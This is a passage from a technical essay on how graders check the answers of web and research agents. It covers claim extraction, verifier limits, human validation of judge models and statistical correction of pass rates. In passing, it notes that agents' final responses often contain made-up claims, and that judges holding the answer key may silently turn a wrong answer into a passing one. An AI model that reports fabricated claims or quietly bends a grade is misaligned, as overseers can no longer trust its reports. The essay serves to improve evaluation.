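| Wrong link | the Halden link follows the range figure | the Halden link goes with the launch date | the agent gets blamed for a bad citation |

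When the extractor silently corrects a wrong ID in the agent's answer, the log shows the fewest signs of error. The extracted ID matches the answer key, and the verifier correctly explains the match. Finding the error requires comparing the extracted ID with the agent's original answer, as the quotation check does.

Ordinary code can make the same mistake if it uses the answer key during extraction. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of how to grade a data-analysis agent, describes a program that collects candidate numbers from the agent's output and picks the one closest to the expected value. Suppose the expected value is 48 and the agent writes, "I first got 48, but the correct figure is 52." If both numbers are candidates, the program picks 48 and the wrong answer passes.

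When the extractor drops a value that the schema requires, the log shows a null and a failed check but no explanation, because the code never called the verifier. Repeating the extraction can recover the value. In a report without a schema, a dropped claim leaves no log entry, so finding it requires a search for passages that no extracted claim covers.

Dropped values seem to be rare in short answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a human audit of 200 questions in which the extractor returned one stated answer as empty and the grader accepted one answer that named the wrong stadium. Long lists are harder to grade. *PANINI-DR* (2026), which describes a research agent, warns that a grading pass can overlook valid list items, so its graders make three passes over each answer and keep the pass with the highest F1. This recovers overlooked items but also favours passes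 that are too generous.

Many graders recheck only failures. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), code first looks for an exact match with the expected answer, and a judge model then reviews the answers that don't match. The grader in *Grading the Grader* sends failures to a more lenient judge, which reads the agent's full output instead of the extracted numbers. This judge can find a value that the extractor missed, but neither system's second check would correct a false pass.

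Reviewing only the answers that fail exact matching can also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose exact matching wrongly fails 10% of right answers, and a judge's review recovers 80% of those but also accepts 5% of wrong answers. An agent with 60 right answers out of 100 scores about 61, but an agent with 10 scores about 14, because it has more wrong answers for the judge to accept. The log should therefore mark every pass that came from the review, so that someone can check a sample.

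Logging each claim next to the passage it came from makes lost qualifiers visible. Code can list the numbers, dates and negations in the passage and flag any that are missing from the claim. Some flags will be false alarms, because the missing detail may belong to a different claim from the same sentence. A second model call can settle the flagged cases by comparing the claim with the passage, without using the cited page.

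An extractor can also distort a statement by adding a claim. In *Reasoning-CV*, Zheng and Lee (2025) had GPT-4o split the claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. It produced the original claim and an extra one, "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team". The extra claim is true, so a grader that reports the share of true claims would give this false statement 50%.

When extraction merges items, the resulting error can look like the agent's. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of a faster version of VeriScore, gives an example from a response about navigating a rainforest. The response listed unpredictable weather, which can lead to sudden rainstorms, as one challenge. VeriScore extracted the claim that *navigating* a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and its verifier rejected it. For structured answers, code can check that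 all the quotations for one record come from the same list item. The white desk at $59.99 would fail that check because its colour and price come from different items.

If the extractor attaches the wrong link to a claim, the log shows a page that doesn't support the claim, just as it would for a bad citation by the agent. It is then useful to check the claim against the answer's other links. If one supports it, a person can read the passage and decide whether the agent or the extractor chose the wrong link.

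### What a better verifier can't repair

A verifier can reject a bad claim, but it can't restore one that the extractor left out. If the extractor captures a share $c$ of the false statements in a report and the verifier catches a share $v$ of those, the grader detects

$$D = c\,v \leq c.$$

In the tests of Claimify, VeriScore captured 56.1% of the verifiable content and Claimify captured 87.6%. If both capture false statements at the same rate as true ones, a verifier that catches 90% of the false claims it receives would find about 50% of all errors with VeriScore's claims and 79% with Claimify's. Even a perfect verifier would find only 56% with VeriScore's claims.

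Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, found a similar limit in fact-checking. Their system divides a claim into slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and copies passages from the evidence for each slot that applies. It then decides whether the passages support the claim. A later verifier can keep that verdict, withdraw support, or change a rejection to support, but it can't add a passage that the extraction step missed.

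The later verifier was good at catching patchwork evidence, in which each passage supports one part of the claim but the passages describe different events. These errors became less common on every dataset. Errors about the wrong person or event, or the wrong property of the right one, persisted because the verifier's input lacked the passage needed to correct them.

The extractor in this study selected passages from evidence, whereas a web-agent grader extracts claims from an answer, but in both cases a checker that sees only the extracted material can't recover what the extractor missed. The study's verifier could correct some wrongly rejected claims only because a separate scan compared the whole claim with every three-sentence stretch of evidence. A second check of a web agent's answer also has to use the original text rather than the same extracted JSON.

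The fixed slots themselves did much of the damage. This table shows accuracy on short claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole claim | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| Fill six fixed slots | 64.6% | 61.1% |
| Fill the slots, then recheck the whole claim | 84.5% | 78.7% |
| Split into as many small claims as needed | 87.2% | 93.3% |

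The six general-purpose slots lowered Gemma's accuracy by 27.6 points, while flexible splitting raised it by 4.6. These models are small, and a *Mind2Web 2* schema should suit its task better than general-purpose slots. But the recheck is worth copying: after checking the desk's colour and price separately, a grader can also check that a single desk on the page has both. This catches cases where the colour and price match different products.

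### How much extraction errors change a score

VetScore grades a model's answers to veterinary questions. The answers cite short excerpts from research articles. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) examined how a model had split 120 segments of these answers, most about a sentence long, into claims. They found problems in 11 segments: five slight changes of meaning, three incomplete splits, two unresolved references and one case of uninformative claims.

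Correcting these claims by hand and grading them again changed the scores of the flawed segments by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments. No omissions or invented claims were found, but with a sample of this size, either problem could still affect up to about 2.5% of segments.

Wan and colleagues got a much worse result, judging 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one response to be faulty extractions. The two findings are compatible because Wan and colleagues also counted repetition and vague wording as faults. In addition, SAFE extracts claims one sentence at a time, while VetScore's extractor can read everything back to the previous heading.

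The effect of an extraction error also depends on the scoring rule. VetScore averages over the claims in a segment (about four per segment), so one slightly wrong claim has a limited effect. In the LLaVA script, one wrong null in a critical field lowers the score from 0.8 to 0. The small change in VetScore is therefore weak evidence that extraction errors would have little effect on a grader with many critical checks.

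A better extractor can improve the verdicts even when the verifier stays the same. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, kept the verifier fixed and changed only how an 8-billion-parameter model extracted the claims. With FActScore's prompt, the model averaged 22.9 claims per input, and verification F1 was 65.5. With VeriScore's prompt, it averaged 8.3 claims, and F1 was 69.8. Training the extractor to suit this verifier raised F1 to 71.8.

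### When splitting a claim helps

Splitting a claim into parts helps when the true parts hide a false one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a medical claim with three parts, one of which gets the direction of nerve-cell degeneration wrong. Strong support for the other two parts can lead a verifier to accept the whole claim. Checking the parts separately reveals the error, but the claim is rejected only if one refuted part is enough to reject it. In one place, *CREDENCE* describes its rule as a majority vote, which would accept this claim by two votes to one.

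Requiring every part of a split claim to pass also causes some true claims to fail. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true parts, independently, a true claim with four parts passes only $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of the time. So splitting can reduce false passes while increasing false fails, and the net effect depends on the share of claims that are true.

This may partly explain why Zheng and Lee found that splitting claims made verification worse. A 7-billion-parameter verifier averaged 73.3 on whole claims and 65.7 after another model had split them. On claims that combine four linked facts, which might seem to need splitting most, its score fell from 67.0 to 53.1. The parts of these claims often depend on one another, so a part can lose its meaning when it stands alone.

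Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, show that the evidence matters as much as the split. They divided 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each one. Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims. It received either the matched sentences for each sub-claim or the same full set of evidence repeated after every sub-claim. The table shows F1, which was 0.564 when the model judged the claims without splitting them:

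| Verdicts given for the sub-claims | Matched evidence | Repeated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts from annotators | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| Verdicts predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| Verdicts predicted by a graph neural network | 0.584 | 0.442 |
| None | 0.549 | 0.581 |

Splitting claims produced a statistically significant gain over leaving them whole only when the evidence was matched and the verdicts were correct. Noisy verdicts did limited damage when the evidence was matched, but F1 fell well below the whole-claim result when the evidence was repeated. On two other datasets, the model received sub-claims with repeated evidence and no verdicts. Splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and made no significant difference on the other.

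Akhter and colleagues also argue that a cautious verifier does less damage than one that guesses. Their graph neural network was much worse than Qwen at judging sub-claims, but it labeled them "unverified" more than twice as often, and the final results were similar. The evidence is thin, because the network's F1 with matched evidence varied widely between runs. The network also detected only 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for Qwen, so its caution alone doesn't make it a safe grader.

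Web-agent graders usually work with evidence that falls between matched and repeated. Each claim has its own link, but the linked page may be long and cover many other subjects. If the extractor attaches the wrong link to a claim, the verifier no longer has the matched evidence that made splitting the answer useful.

Earlier studies also found mixed results. According to Akhter and colleagues, *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) found that the benefit of splitting depended on how the split was defined and how evidence was assigned to each part. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting barely changed GPT-4's results but made checking two to four times as expensive. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting numerical claims into sub-questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions led the model towards side issues.

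### The BrowseComp grader

Some graders extract and judge in one call. The BrowseComp prompt, which *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) reproduces for its Chinese version of the benchmark, gives a judge model the question, the agent's response and the correct answer. The judge must write down the final answer it finds in the response, or "None", then explain whether it matches the correct answer and answer yes or no. It may allow a small margin of error in numerical answers, and it must not try to solve the problem itself.

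Extracting and checking the answer in one call per response suits a question with one short answer, because there is little to split or lose. The main weakness is that the model has the key while it extracts, so it could silently correct 44b5560. The output records the extracted answer separately, which makes a string check easy, but that check won't help if the response discusses several candidates and the model picks the one that matches the key.

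*InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that combine several sources, avoids this problem with a separate extraction prompt. The prompt contains the task and the response but no answer key, and the model must copy the answer exactly as the response presents it. The extra computation can be small, because the next call only compares two short strings instead of rereading the whole response.

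*ContextBudget* (2026), a study of search agents, used a one-call grader to judge answers to BrowseComp-Plus, a related benchmark. Results from two independent judges with the same prompt differed by less than 1%.

Agreement between judges can't reveal mistakes they share, and both may copy the answer key. *ContextBudget* cites a report from the benchmark's developers that judge models' verdicts closely matched human annotations. The study's prompt tells the judge to accept an answer with extra details if they are correct, but gives it no evidence for checking them.

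One-call graders can also give credit for an empty answer. *PANINI-DR* keeps some official verdicts even when they credit an empty answer, but for another benchmark its code scores blank answers as zero without calling a judge.

### VeriFastScore

VeriScore makes about 60 calls to models and search engines for an average response: 14 to extract claims, 23 to search and 23 to verify. VeriFastScore searches for each sentence of the response, puts all the results into one prompt, and has a single model list the claims and label them supported or unsupported. Long answers are harder to grade in one call because the model has to find many claims and match each to evidence.

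Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model, Llama 3.1 8B, on thousands of responses that VeriScore had already graded. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models. The researchers report that it was 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, but their average times, about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for the model, give a ratio of only 4.5.

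The results for individual claims are weaker. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave another 18% a different label, and missed 15%. It is therefore better suited to ranking models than to showing a user which sentence is wrong. Because VeriScore supplied both the training data and the reference scores, these figures measure how closely VeriFastScore matches VeriScore, not how accurate it is.

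In a human review of 401 claims from 21 responses, VeriFastScore invented no claims but missed some in 29% of the responses. Extracting from the whole response also has advantages, as in the rainforest example, where it correctly linked the rainstorms to the weather.

Training was essential. When GPT-4o was instead prompted with three examples to extract and check claims in one step, it missed 71% of the claims VeriScore extracted, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's. Current models would probably do better, but that result is a reason not to assume that merging the two prompts will work.

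Checking several claims in one call can reduce accuracy. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, Qwen3.6-Plus matched human labels in 95.4% of cases when it checked facts separately and 93.1% when it checked them in batches. Batching reduced the cost by 28% but produced about 1.5 times as many errors.

### FaStfact

FaStfact keeps the two steps but lets the extractor settle some claims itself. The extractor gives each claim one of six labels: "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant", a "likely" version of the first two, or "unsure". The system accepts "supported", "non-supported" or "irrelevant" only if the extractor gave that label a probability above a set threshold. All other claims go to a web search and a separate verifier.

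FaStfact also processes many sentences at once and retrieves whole web pages instead of short search snippets. Wan and colleagues compared it with other graders, all running on the same model. In their tests, the score based on human annotations was 0.792:

| Grader | Score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 4,480 |

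FaStfact came closest to the human score and used about a quarter of VeriScore's tokens. The comparison may favour FaStfact, because annotators made the human claim lists by correcting FaStfact's lists. Its errors also went in opposite directions and partly cancelled in the overall score. It gave biographies 0.677, compared with a human score of 0.522, and gave a set of essays and advice 0.774, compared with 0.889. The average gap across the five groups of questions was about 0.07, while the gap in the overall score was 0.012.

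People agreed with 69% of the system's exact verdicts on biographies, compared with 95% on questions from experts. The 69% figure includes claims the verifier checked, so it doesn't measure how often the extractor was wrong when it settled a claim by itself. The comparison also doesn't isolate how many calls skipping the verifier saves, because processing longer passages reduces the number too.

An extractor may be able to verify a well-known, stable fact from memory, such as the boiling point of water, but it can't verify today's price of a desk that way. It also can't determine from memory whether a cited page supports a claim, so a grader that checks attribution has to open the page, however high the extractor's confidence is.

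### Comparing the two designs directly

The closest comparison on cited answers comes from VetScore. Kartáč and colleagues also had judge models score each segment in one call, without extracting claims. The table shows how well the scores correlated with scores based on expert labels:

| Judge | Separate steps | One call |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.760 | 0.455 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.727 | 0.325 |
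| Gemma 4 31B | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.611 | 0.321 |

The separate steps did much better with every judge, but the comparison gave them an advantage. Experts labelled the same extracted claims, and a formula combined their labels as VetScore does, giving more weight to claims that could cause harm. In the single call, the model had to estimate the result without a list of claims. The comparison didn't test listing and labelling every claim in one call, as VeriFastScore does.

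The veterinary answers also came from models given a fixed set of articles, not from agents browsing the web. None of these studies compares one-call and two-step grading on the same web-agent answers. For a short answer with an answer key, one call is a reasonable default if code checks the extracted string. For an answer with many fields or citations, separate steps are better supported, mainly because they leave a record that someone can audit.

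Someone could test this directly with saved answers to questions such as the LLaVA task, without new agents or tasks. They could change one character of the commit ID in half of the answers, run both graders on all of them, and measure how often each grader silently corrects a changed ID and how often it rejects a right answer that was left unchanged.

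## Measuring the grader's own error rate

Developers usually measure a grader's error rate by having people answer the same small questions and comparing the verdicts. *Mind2Web 2* reports that 99.03% of its grader's verdicts were correct by this comparison.

### Where the 99.03% comes from

Gou and colleagues picked 15 tasks at random and took two answers to each, from different agents. They hadn't used these answers to tune the grading scripts. They left out answers that failed completely, because grading those would reveal little.

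One person did the evaluation. They had never worked on the scripts but knew the tasks well from labelling the agents' errors. They first read the 15 rubric trees without seeing any answers or grades, and accepted all of them, with small suggestions about partial credit for two. The evaluator then did the verifier's job, reading each answer and its sources and entering 1 or 0 for every bottom-level check.

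The 30 answers had 720 checks in total. A program compared the evaluator's verdicts with the grader's and found 35 disagreements. The evaluator had to explain each one and indicate whether it might have been an oversight. An experienced developer of the grading scripts then reviewed the disagreements and discussed them with the evaluator. They settled on these causes:

| Cause of the disagreement | Checks |
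|---|---|
| The evaluator made a mistake | 27 |
| The saved page lacked text from a collapsed section | 4 |
| The verifier was too strict or too lenient | 3 |
| Two cited pages gave different years | 1 |

In the last case, an answer gave the year 2016 and cited two pages, one with 2016 and the other with 2017. The evaluator failed the answer, but the benchmark requires only one supporting page, so Gou and colleagues don't count this as a grader error. That leaves 7 errors in 720 checks, or 0.97%.

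### What the evaluation could have missed

Before the review, the evaluator and the grader agreed on 685 of the 720 checks, or 95.1%. The rise to 99.03% comes mostly from attributing 27 disagreements to errors by the evaluator. This attribution is plausible, because people make careless mistakes when they check dozens of similar facts. But a developer of the grading scripts, who had an interest in the result, took part in the decision. A fairer review would use a second outsider who didn't know which verdict came from the grader.

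Nobody re-examined the 685 checks on which the two agreed. If both were wrong on 1% of those, the grader's errors would double to about 14.

The evaluation also doesn't score extraction separately. The evaluator worked from the answer itself, so an extraction error could have shown up as a disagreement, but none of the listed causes involves the extractor. The extractor may have made no mistake that changed a verdict, or the evaluator may have overlooked the same details, since a person expecting 44b5506 can easily misread 44b5560.

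The 99.03% figure also doesn't distinguish false passes from false fails. The four errors from collapsed sections were presumably false fails, because the grader couldn't find the evidence. Gou and colleagues don't say how many of the other three were false passes. The figure predates their October 2025 changes to several tasks.

### How small error rates add up

An average *Mind2Web 2* tree has 34 bottom-level checks. If each verdict has a 99.03% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that an answer gets at least one wrong verdict is

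$$1-0.9903^{34}\approx 0.28.$$

So about 28% of answers would contain a wrong verdict. For the largest tree, which has 357 checks, the chance is about 97%.

The result is sensitive to how many of the disagreements and agreements the review got right:

| Assumption | Grader errors in 720 checks | Error rate per check | Answers with a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published review is right | 7 | 1.0% | 28% |
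| Both were also wrong on 1% of the checks they agreed on | 14 | 1.9% | 49% |
| The evaluator was right every time | 35 | 4.9% | 82% |

The last row is an implausible upper extreme for the disagreements. But even if the review was perfect, seven errors are too few for a precise estimate. If the checks were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 2.0% per check, so between 15% and 50% of answers would contain a wrong verdict.

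Real errors probably cluster, because one collapsed section can hide the evidence for several checks, and one misread name can affect every check about that person. At the published rate, answers average 0.33 wrong verdicts each, however the errors are distributed. If errors always came in groups of four, only about 8% of answers would have any, but each of those would have four wrong verdicts. Gou and colleagues don't report how the seven errors were spread over the 30 answers.

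A wrong verdict may leave an answer's score unchanged or, on a critical check, reduce it to zero, so the most useful error rate would be the share of answers with a wrong final score. The evaluation could have included this rate, because the software also calculated the higher-level scores from the evaluator's verdicts.

Gou and colleagues contrast their 99% with earlier graders for simpler web tasks, which typically agreed with people less than 90% of the time. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these graders, WebJudge, for agents that operate websites. WebJudge lists a task's key requirements, selects the important screenshots, and decides whether the agent completed the task. It does not use the agent's final response, partly because those often contain made-up claims. With o4-mini, its verdicts matched human labels for 85.7% of tasks on average,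 ranging from 82.3% to 89.3% depending on the agent.

WebJudge checks different things, such as whether an agent applied the right filter on a shopping site. It also gives one verdict per task, whereas the 99.03% is per check. If errors were independent, only 72% of *Mind2Web 2* answers would have no wrong verdicts, which is below WebJudge's 85.7%. Many of the remaining answers would still get the right overall result, so neither this comparison nor the one between 99% and 90% shows which grader is better.

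### How experts checked AgenticFinBench

The validation of *AgenticFinBench* used more people. Two of three senior financial experts labelled each sampled item independently, without knowing which model had written the response, and the third resolved disagreements. They checked the auditor's verdicts on claims and a judge model's decisions about the rubric items:

| Item | Sample | Model matches final label | κ | The two experts agree | κ |
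|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim supported by the trace? | 2,126 | 92.3% | 0.81 | 93.1% | 0.86 |
| Is the ungrounded claim true? | 1,372 | 91.6% | 0.82 | 90.3% | 0.81 |
| Does the response meet a requirement? | 1,827 | 87.1% | 0.73 | 86.4% | 0.73 |
| Does the response make a listed error? | 1,128 | 84.8% | 0.70 | 85.4% | 0.71 |

In this design, two experts label every sampled item, so they can catch each other's mistakes even when the model agrees with one of them. Double labeling also shows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the difficulty of the questions.

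The paper describes the model's agreement with the experts as comparable to the experts' agreement with each other. This is slightly generous, because the two columns measure different things. When the two experts disagreed about the trace, the third had to side with one of them. An average expert therefore matched the final label on

$$93.1\%+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 6.9\%\approx 96.6\%$$

of claims, compared with 92.3% for the auditor. The experts had an advantage, since their own votes helped to determine the label. Still, the auditor was probably a little less reliable than a single expert.

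Responses in this benchmark average about 56 claims, so an error rate of 7.7% would mean about four wrong trace verdicts per response. Averages over many responses can still be stable. Across three runs of the evaluation on the same 100 questions, a configuration's mean quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.26 points.

The researchers also had MiMo-V2.6, a model from a family that wasn't being tested, judge the rubric items for 100 questions. Its ranking of the configurations was similar to DeepSeek's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no clear sign that DeepSeek favoured responses from its own model. In all these tests, the auditor could still be counted as successful on a claim that had lost its date during extraction.

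### When the experts are wrong

Expert labels can be much less reliable than these agreement rates suggest. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published a peer-reviewed first-author paper, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about.

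About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. To make false claims, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing a cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or attributing a finding to the wrong source. This was much easier than checking whether an unfamiliar claim is true, because they only had to confirm that the change introduced an error. For true claims, they chose narrow statements with citations, and a model and then a person checked that the source supported them.

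The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though they knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. These figures imply that the specialists accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted false claims.

Huang and colleagues therefore treat labels as provisional. Their method, called Audit-then-Score, works like this:

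1. Experts give each claim a label and a written reason.
2. A new verifier checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it must submit its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, either an expert or another AI agent, compares the two arguments and changes the label if the new one is stronger.
4. The verifier then gets its score from the revised labels.

Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9% with experts as auditors and increasingly capable verifiers. In the first audit round, experts corrected their own mistake on 22.4% of the hidden claims after reading a correct argument, while a wrong argument misled them on 2.8%. Some of the improvement may come simply from checking the claims again.

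On another 11.2% of the hidden claims, the expert and the verifier were both wrong in that round. Reviewing disagreements can't fix these errors until a better verifier disagrees with the expert. The *Mind2Web 2* evaluation can't catch such errors either, and it had no hidden claims for measuring how common they were.

Revising labels can also introduce bias, because a verifier that produces persuasive arguments can change the labels used to score it. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels. Building the benchmark took over 400 hours of expert work. On the test set, the experts spent 65.5% of their time on the initial labelling and the rest on the three audit rounds.

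The 60.8% figure makes the 27 human mistakes in the *Mind2Web 2* evaluation easier to believe, and it is a good reason to include some items with known answers among those that people label. It isn't an estimate of how well the *Mind2Web 2* evaluator did, because the specialists were checking scientific claims chosen for their importance and risk, which is harder than checking whether a page shows a white desk.

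### A test procedure

Someone building a new grader could combine the strengths of these studies:

1. **Hold out answers.** Collect answers from several agents and set some aside before anyone adjusts a prompt. If one prompt serves many tasks, set aside whole tasks too.
2. **Label the extraction.** Two people read each answer and write down the correct value of every field, or the correct list of claims, without seeing the extractor's output.
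3. **Label the checks.** They then judge the correct claims against the saved pages or the answer key, without seeing the grader's verdicts. A third person resolves disagreements.
4. **Test the verifier alone.** Run it on the hand-made extractions.
5. **Test the whole grader.** Run it on the original answers.
6. **Plant errors.** Change one thing at a time and run the grader again.
7. **Repeat the runs.** Run every test at least three times with the same settings.

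*EAVer* (2026), which describes a system for checking long answers, scores extraction separately from verdicts, and a grader's developer should do the same. *EAVer* pairs extracted claims with human-written ones if their text similarity is at least 0.5, then calculates F1 from the matches. This catches missing and superfluous claims. But "commit 44b5560" and "commit 44b5506" are similar enough to match, so if the extractor silently corrected a wrong hash in the answer, the result would still count as a good extraction. Identifiers, numbers, dates and negations in the extraction labels therefore need an exact comparison.

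Running the verifier on claims extracted by hand shows how much each step contributes to the grader's errors. If the verifier gets 97% of these claims right but the whole grader gets only 92% right, about five of the eight points of error come from extraction, and a better verifier would do little to remove them. Kartáč and colleagues used a version of this test when they corrected flawed extractions by hand and graded them again.

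The planted errors should include wrong values, missing fields, false links (such as another contributor's profile link in the LLaVA task) and other errors that can pass from extraction to checking. The log should show whether the extractor copied the change and whether the verifier then gave the right verdict. The unchanged answer should also go through the grader, because a grader that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

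The number of planted errors limits how precisely the test can measure the grader's false-pass rate. If the grader catches all of 100 planted errors, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. These rates also apply only to errors like the planted ones. Agents' own mistakes may be harder to spot, so the developer still needs a sample of them.

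Running the grader repeatedly reveals verdicts that change by chance. Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times with GPT-4o at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the agents' success rates still had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points. Repeated runs can't replace human labels, because they don't reveal mistakes that the grader makes every time.

Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole answers or tasks instead of single checks. *AgenticFinBench* resamples questions because claims in the same response are correlated. The *Mind2Web 2* evaluation has about 24 checks per answer. If verdicts within an answer had a correlation of 0.1, the 720 checks would provide only as much information as about 218 independent checks.

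### Correcting the pass rate

With the two error rates, a developer can estimate the true pass rate from the one the grader reports. Let $\pi$ be the true share of good claims, $\alpha$ the false-pass rate (the share of bad claims that the grader accepts), and $\beta$ the false-fail rate (the share of good claims that it rejects). The observed pass rate $q$ consists of the good claims it accepts and the bad claims it accepts:

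$$q=\pi(1-\beta)+(1-\pi)\alpha=\alpha+\pi(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

Suppose a grader passes 60% of an agent's claims, with a false-pass rate of 5% and a false-fail rate of 20%. Then

$$\pi=\frac{0.60-0.05}{1-0.05-0.20}=\frac{0.55}{0.75}\approx 0.73.$$

The agent was correct about 73% of the time, so the grader's score was 13 points too low. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

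*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the grader overrates an agent whose true pass rate is below $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and underrates one whose rate is above it. In this example, the threshold is $0.05/0.25=20\%$. This shrinks the differences between agents, so a true difference of 20 points appears as 15 in the raw scores.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

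$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\dfrac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_0}+\pi^2\dfrac{\beta(1-\beta)}{m_1}}{(1-\alpha-\beta)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of claims graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good claims that people labelled to measure the error rates. With 1,000 graded claims and 100 labelled claims of each kind, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 65% to 82%.

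Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-fail rate. Labelling 150 good claims and 50 bad ones, instead of 100 of each, would reduce the margin from about 9 points to 8 with the same total number of labels. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with about ten labels of each kind, to decide how to divide the rest.

The formula assumes that every claim is either good or bad, that the human labels are right, and that the error rates are the same for the labelled claims and the ones being corrected. The two sets can have different mixes of good and bad claims. The grader must also be better than chance, so $\alpha+\beta$ has to be less than 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges. If both error rates are 40%, the denominator is 0.2, and a two-point error in $q$ becomes a ten-point error in the result.

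The error rates must also use the same unit as the pass rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge model that monitored a transaction agent, estimated the share of failure patterns the judge caught. Its correction is only illustrative because it needed the share of failed conversation turns the judge caught. Similarly, the error rate per check in *Mind2Web 2* can't correct the share of tasks an agent completes. That requires error rates for whole tasks, which depend on how the rubric tree combines the checks.

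Even with the right unit, the correction only adjusts an average. It can't show which claims the grader got wrong or account for claims the extractor missed.

### Error rates can differ between agents

A grader's error rates measured on one agent may not hold for others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge model to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. It measured the judge's error rates on labelled pairs that all involved AI reviewers, then used the same rates for pairs of human reviewers, which the paper describes as plausible but untested.

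The results for WebJudge make it possible to test this assumption on web agents. For each agent, Xue and colleagues report the success rates according to people and to WebJudge, and how often the two agreed. With 300 tasks per agent, these figures determine the numbers of false passes and false fails. For OpenAI's Operator, people counted 184 successes and WebJudge counted 175, and they disagreed on 49 tasks, so there were 29 false fails and 20 false passes.

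The table shows the error rates for four agents with o4-mini as the judge. The last column corrects WebJudge's score using the error rates for Operator:

| Agent | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Success, by people | Success, by WebJudge | Corrected with Operator's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 17.2% | 15.8% | 61.3% | 58.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 9.9% | 23.7% | 56.3% | 47.3% | 44.9% |
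| SeeAct | 10.1% | 25.0% | 30.7% | 30.0% | 19.0% |
| Browser Use | 4.8% | 24.4% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 13.1% |

The correction necessarily recovers Operator's real success rate, but it makes the estimate for each of the other three agents less accurate than the uncorrected score. The corrected estimate for Browser Use is less than half its real success rate, because WebJudge was much less likely to accept Browser Use's failures as successes than Operator's.

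These agents work differently, and Operator often produces very long records, which may explain why its failures were harder to detect. A grader's error rates could also vary between agents that produce text answers. The grader may miss more errors in a 3,000-word report than in a short list, or reject more good claims from an agent whose sources block automated browsers. A developer should therefore label a sample from each agent before correcting that agent's score, and publish the uncorrected score and both error rates next to the corrected one. If there are only enough labels for one agent, leaving the other agents' scores uncorrected is safer.
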